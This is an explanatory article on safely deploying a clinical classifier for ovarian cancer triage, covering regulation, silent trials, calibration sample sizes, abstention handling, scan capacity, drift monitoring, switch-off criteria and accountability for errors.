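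The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a programme to reform the rules for software and AI. The programme includes the AI Airlock, launched in 2024, in which the agency works with manufacturers on problems that existing rules handle badly. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have also jointly published principles on planned changes, but these are guidance and do not give manufacturers the legal route for such changes that Congress created in 2022.

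The table compares the European and British rules on calibration, indeterminate results and changes.

| Rules | Must the manufacturer show calibrated risks? | How do indeterminate results count? | Does a new threshold or band need review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device and diagnostic regulations | No explicit requirement; blood tests need evidence such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | No explicit rule | Not named, but the notified body may have to approve substantial changes |
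| EU AI Act | No explicit requirement; the manufacturer must state its accuracy measures | No explicit rule | Yes if the change is substantial, unless the original assessment covered it |
| British regulations of 2002 | No explicit requirement | No explicit rule | Not named; depends on the product's class and the size of the change |

A notified body can still ask for a calibration plot or a full account of the abstentions as part of the clinical evidence, and a careful one probably would. But the law does not require it to, so a hospital that buys ADNEX or a similar tool cannot take a CE mark as proof that a predicted risk of 10% is accurate for its own patients.

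## Safe use in a hospital

Even after regulators approve a classifier, a hospital has to check whether it works on local patients. Suppose a hospital network that triages 10,000 women a year buys a classifier that estimates ovarian cancer risk from age, CA125 and ultrasound features. The classifier abstains on 15% of the women, the share for whom the simple rules were inconclusive in ROCkeTS. Of the 10,000 women, 5.7% have cancer, as in the first phase of that study.

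When hospitals buy a tool, its popularity is weak evidence that it works. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted tool that ranked patients poorly and was badly calibrated when outside researchers tested it. The purchase contract should give the hospitals each woman's predicted risk, because nobody can check calibration from verdicts alone. It should also require the company to announce every update in advance, so that the hospitals don't test one version and use another on patients.

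### Testing without showing the results

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients but the staff treating them do not see its output. Kwong and colleagues ran one at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their network used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back data but 0.50, no better than chance, on 150 new patients, because it labelled every kidney as blocked.

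The team first suspected a change in the patient population, since the new patients were younger and more of their blockages were on the right. Adding age and side of blockage to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the network on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84. The team then retrained the network and ran a second silent trial on 202 more patients, where the AUC was 0.92. The team needed the second trial because it had used the first to find the fix.

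A silent trial also shows whether inputs arrive on time and how often the classifier abstains. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model of children's length of stay for six months and checked its results every month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how an NHS team used a silent trial of chest X-ray software to prepare the safety case that an NHS standard requires of hospitals. But the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that no formal guidance on silent trials exists. Hospitals therefore have to choose their own pass mark, and should do so before they see any results.

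The people running the trial also have to decide what to do if the model's hidden risk estimate is 80% for a woman whose doctor has just discharged her. One option is for a doctor outside the clinic to review such cases after the clinic has made its decision. This slightly contaminates the trial, but ignoring the estimate would be hard to defend if the woman had cancer.

### How many cancers the calibration check needs

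If doctors will act at a predicted risk of 10%, the most important thing to check is whether that prediction is accurate. Small tests can be misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 100 covid patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30%. Estimating the model's calibration slope precisely took 949 patients, of whom 408 had the outcome. The number would differ for ovarian cancer, because it depends on how common the outcome is and how widely the predictions are spread. Riley and colleagues say that the calibration curve should at least be precise around the thresholds used for decisions.

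The hospitals can make a rough calculation for their own threshold. Suppose they look at women with predicted risks between 5% and 15%, and want to know the share with cancer to within 3 percentage points. If the true share is 10%, the number of women they need in that range is

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² = 384

About 38 of the 384 would have cancer. If a fifth of all patients have predicted risks in that range, the hospitals must include about 1,920 women, of whom about 110 would have cancer. The hospital network sees that many women in ten weeks, but a clinic with 600 patients a year would need more than three years. A check of this size could distinguish a true risk of 10% from one of 20%, but not from one of 12%.

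The results take longer than ten weeks because only women who have surgery get a prompt diagnosis from a pathologist. In the first phase of ROCkeTS, 551 of 857 women had surgery. Across both phases, five of the 88 cancers were found only during the 12 months of follow-up. The hospitals should therefore allow about 15 months for the whole check. The wait is worthwhile because doctors have not yet acted on the classifier's output, so it cannot have biased these data, as it could once they start using it.

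### Checking the inputs

A classifier can also fail when its inputs change. Menon and colleagues measured every CA125 sample in UKCTOCS at a single laboratory, which belonged to a national quality scheme. Sundar and colleagues also used one laboratory service for ROCkeTS, so neither study shows how well the tools work when hospitals use different test kits.

Suppose a laboratory switches to a CA125 kit that reads 20% higher. A CA125 of 30 becomes 36, above the old cut-off of 35, and a Risk of Malignancy Index of 215 becomes 258, above the cut-off of 250. The effect on ROCA could be worse because ROCA compares each woman with her own earlier results, and everyone's CA125 would appear to rise at once. Before switching, the laboratory should run both kits on the same samples and tell whoever manages the classifier about any difference.

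Ultrasound features depend on who does the scan. The sonographers in ROCkeTS needed no minimum experience, only the short training course and exam. Ultrasound experts then reviewed a sample of the images and reports centrally. Sundar and colleagues say the findings were similar among sonographers who passed this review, though they did not publish the figures. They recommend training and quality checks wherever hospitals adopt ADNEX.

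Training alone may not be enough to make sonographers' readings reliable. UKCTOCS trained and accredited its sonographers and monitored their work, but when an expert later reviewed stored images of ovaries recorded as normal, the expert's readings differed significantly from the sonographers'. A hospital could have an expert remeasure a sample of each sonographer's images every month and recalculate the risks. The most important differences are those that would change a woman's verdict.

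### What to do when the classifier abstains

When the classifier abstains, it should show the doctor a message with the next step, since clinicians can mistake the absence of a verdict for reassurance. For a woman with an intermediate risk, the message could read: "No verdict. Predicted risk 12%. Cancer is not ruled out. Expert scan booked for 14 May. Dr Shah is responsible until she has acted on the result." For a pregnant woman, the message should be that the classifier has no reliable estimate, and it should not include a number.

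The message should name a doctor because a woman's follow-up can easily be missed between two departments. The doctor who ordered the test should remain responsible until another named doctor accepts the patient, and a deputy should cover any absence. The deadline should run from the original referral. Sundar and colleagues explain that a woman urgently referred in the NHS should learn within 28 days whether she has cancer and start any treatment within 62 days. If she first attends on day 10, the expert scan must happen within about two weeks to leave time for the result.

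In the large UKCTOCS programme, a central computer system received each CA125 result, calculated the ROCA risk, booked the next test and printed the letter, so local clinics did not have to remember who was due back in 12 weeks. Automated "fail-safe" queries helped prevent departures from the protocol, and the quality programme for scans included weekly fail-safe checks.

Psychologists vetted the standard letters. Women with a raised risk were told that it was higher than in the general population and were given telephone numbers for their local centre and the coordinating centre. Staff checked each of these women's letters by hand. Every normal result came with advice to see a family doctor about any symptoms, and women also received this advice at recruitment and at the end of the trial. The advice was needed because screening missed some cancers.

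Menon and colleagues report no errors in classifying or triaging women in more than 345,000 rounds of blood-test screening, but some women did not finish their follow-up. Women attended 346,989 annual tests and completed every required step in 345,570 cases, leaving 1,419 incomplete. If about a tenth of tests led to a repeat, as in the later rounds, roughly 4% of women who needed more tests did not complete them. At that rate, about 60 of the hospital network's 1,500 abstentions a year would go unresolved. The true number might be higher, since the women in UKCTOCS were volunteers and probably more willing than most to attend.

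Good administration also could not guarantee that doctors would follow the protocol. It called for surgery on a few women with a severe ROCA risk and a normal scan, but Menon and colleagues found it hard to persuade clinicians to operate soon. A hospital should decide before launch who settles such disagreements.

### Whether there are enough scans

With 10,000 women a year and a 15% abstention rate, the network needs 1,500 expert scans a year, or 30 a week over 50 working weeks. The table shows what happens if the network has fewer appointments, assuming that every appointment is used and that 12.5% of the women waiting have cancer, the share among women with inconclusive simple-rules results in ROCkeTS.

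| Expert scans available each week | Women waiting after a year | Wait for the next woman | Women with cancer in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100 | 3.6 weeks | 13 |
| 25 | 250 | 10 weeks | 31 |
| 20 | 500 | 25 weeks | 63 |

A shortage of five appointments a week leads to a ten-week wait by the end of the year, though it looks minor in the first month. Ten weeks is almost the time an ovarian cancer takes to double in size, by the estimate that Menon and colleagues cite. If women also miss a tenth of the 25 weekly appointments and need new ones, the wait grows to nearly 17 weeks.

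Thirty appointments would not quite be enough either, because the number of abstentions varies. Chance alone would push the weekly number above 40 once or twice a year. The network therefore needs spare appointments, or permission to buy scans elsewhere when the queue passes a set length.

If the hospital can provide only 25 scans a week, the abstention rate can be at most 12.5%, and must be lower to leave spare capacity. The hospital should narrow the abstention band before launch rather than let who waits depend on the queue. In UKCTOCS, fewer than 1% of women screened by blood test needed a scan, and Menon and colleagues still thought a national programme would need more ultrasound staff.

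### Models that got worse after launch

Clinical models often deteriorate, though not always badly. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will fail. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026), a model that predicts death after surgery ranked patients by risk only modestly less accurately in a prospective test than in its original study.

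A hospital that tracks only AUC can miss a serious decline in a model's performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) applied a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 to emergency patients from the next six years. The model's AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of a decline between 2020 and 2022. A clinic that used a similarly drifting cancer model to plan surgery could have the same problem.

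Drift can affect patients before anyone notices. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a model at Penn Medicine that identified cancer patients likely to die, so that doctors would discuss their wishes with them. During the covid pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths and failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion. A routine check revealed the decline, but Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the model, said many institutions do not routinely monitor their tools.

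*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a study of a tool used for American veterans, identifies changes in the patients and in how common the outcome is as two main causes of drift. Both could happen in an ovarian clinic. For example, if family doctors began referring women at lower CA125 levels, a larger share of the women in the clinic would be healthy.

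### What to track, and why missed cancers appear late

Some warning signs appear within days. *Validation is not enough* (2026) tracks missing and delayed inputs alongside calibration and AUC. The network can also count abstentions. It should see about 125 among the 833 women screened in a month, and the count would rarely fall below 94 or rise above 156 by chance. A count outside that range could mean that the patients, a laboratory or a scanner has changed.

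Missed cancers take much longer to appear because a woman with a negative result usually goes home. In the blood-test arm of UKCTOCS, doctors diagnosed 41 cancers within a year of a negative screen and another 41 later in the screening phase. A longer follow-up finds more missed cancers, but it may also count some that did not exist at the time of the test.

A woman may also go to a different hospital when her symptoms get worse. Menon and colleagues found such cases by linking participants to national cancer and death registries. A registry code was not enough to establish the diagnosis, so a committee reviewed the records of 4,482 women with codes that might indicate ovarian or tubal cancer and confirmed the diagnosis in 2,055.

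Treatment after a positive result distorts the data further. Suppose 57 of 1,000 women have cancer and the classifier detects 51. Surgeons operate on these women and pathologists confirm all 51 cancers. If only two of the six women whose cancers were missed return to the same hospital within a year, the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 96% (51 of 53) instead of 89% (51 of 57). It should therefore follow women with negative results as carefully as those who have surgery, and compare the findings with those of the silent trial.

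Treatment causes a different problem for models that predict future illness. If a model predicts that a woman will develop ovarian cancer and a surgeon removes her ovaries, the cancer may never occur, and the prediction will look wrong. Researchers at Mount Sinai simulated a similar effect with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that retraining a model after doctors have acted on its predictions can make it worse. If treatment saves a patient with a high predicted risk, her record shows warning signs followed by survival, and a model retrained on it may learn that the signs are harmless. This problem affects triage models less, because surgery reveals a tumour that is already there.

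The hospital should also compare results between groups, but small samples can make a tool look safer than it is. In the second kidney trial, the network detected all six blocked kidneys in girls. Even if each came from a different girl, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in girls starts at 54%.

### When to recalibrate, change the band or switch off

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop limits in advance, and retraining only after finding the cause of a problem. The table gives suggested limits for the network, with about 143 cancers expected each quarter. If only chance were at work, the ratio of observed to expected cancers would usually fall between 0.84 and 1.16.

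| Warning sign | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or its format has changed | Laboratory, scanner and software updates | Switch off until staff have fixed and retested it |
| Fewer than 94 or more than 156 abstentions in a month | Inputs and referral patterns | Keep the band unchanged until the cause is clear |
| Observed-to-expected ratio outside 0.84 to 1.16 for two quarters | Inputs, then changes in the patients | Recalibrate |
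| Good calibration, but women wait past the deadline | Unused appointments | Add scans or narrow the band |
| Several cancers among women with very low predicted risks | Tumour types, sonographers and patient groups | Stop using negative verdicts for the women affected |

A clinic with 34 cancers a year could not use the same ratio limits. Its annual ratio could vary by chance between about 0.66 and 1.34, so it would need to pool its data with other hospitals. Even in the large network, the ratio for recent patients is provisional until their follow-up ends.

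If the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital should recalibrate the model, because changing only the abstention band would leave doctors and patients with misleading numbers. The hospital should change the band when the risks are accurate but the consequences of abstaining have changed, for example because the wait for a scan has doubled. It should agree either change with the manufacturer, since the change may need a regulator's review, and then repeat the silent test.

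*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in ovarian health, recommends suspending a system if it lacks required inputs or its performance falls outside the limits. Published accounts of hospitals doing this are scarce. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts when their pattern changed during the first wave of covid.

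Switching off the classifier is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. The hospital network should keep its earlier triage method ready and teach it to new doctors. After a fault, it must also find the women whose results may have been wrong. A fault that lasted four weeks would affect about 800 women, and the hospitals should first review those who went home after a negative result.

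### Who answers for an error

In *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review), a quality specialist named Lawday says that most organisations may have nobody clearly responsible for monitoring AI, and she recommends appointing someone. That person needs the authority to switch the classifier off without waiting for a committee.

People in the hospital should be responsible for what they control, although a court might divide the blame differently. A doctor who ignored clear signs of cancer should answer for that decision, even if the predicted risk was low. If she relied on a predicted risk that managers knew was poorly calibrated, and they had not told her, the managers should answer for the decision. If a woman's cancer grew while she waited for a scan that nobody had booked, whoever ran the follow-up system is at fault, or the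 executives who launched the classifier without enough appointments. The manufacturer should answer for a defect in the software, but the hospital still has to explain why its own checks missed it.

The hospital needs records to investigate errors, so for each woman it should store the inputs, the software version, the predicted risk, the message the doctor saw and what the doctor did next. Whoever investigates an error should tell the woman what went wrong, including when the classifier contributed.
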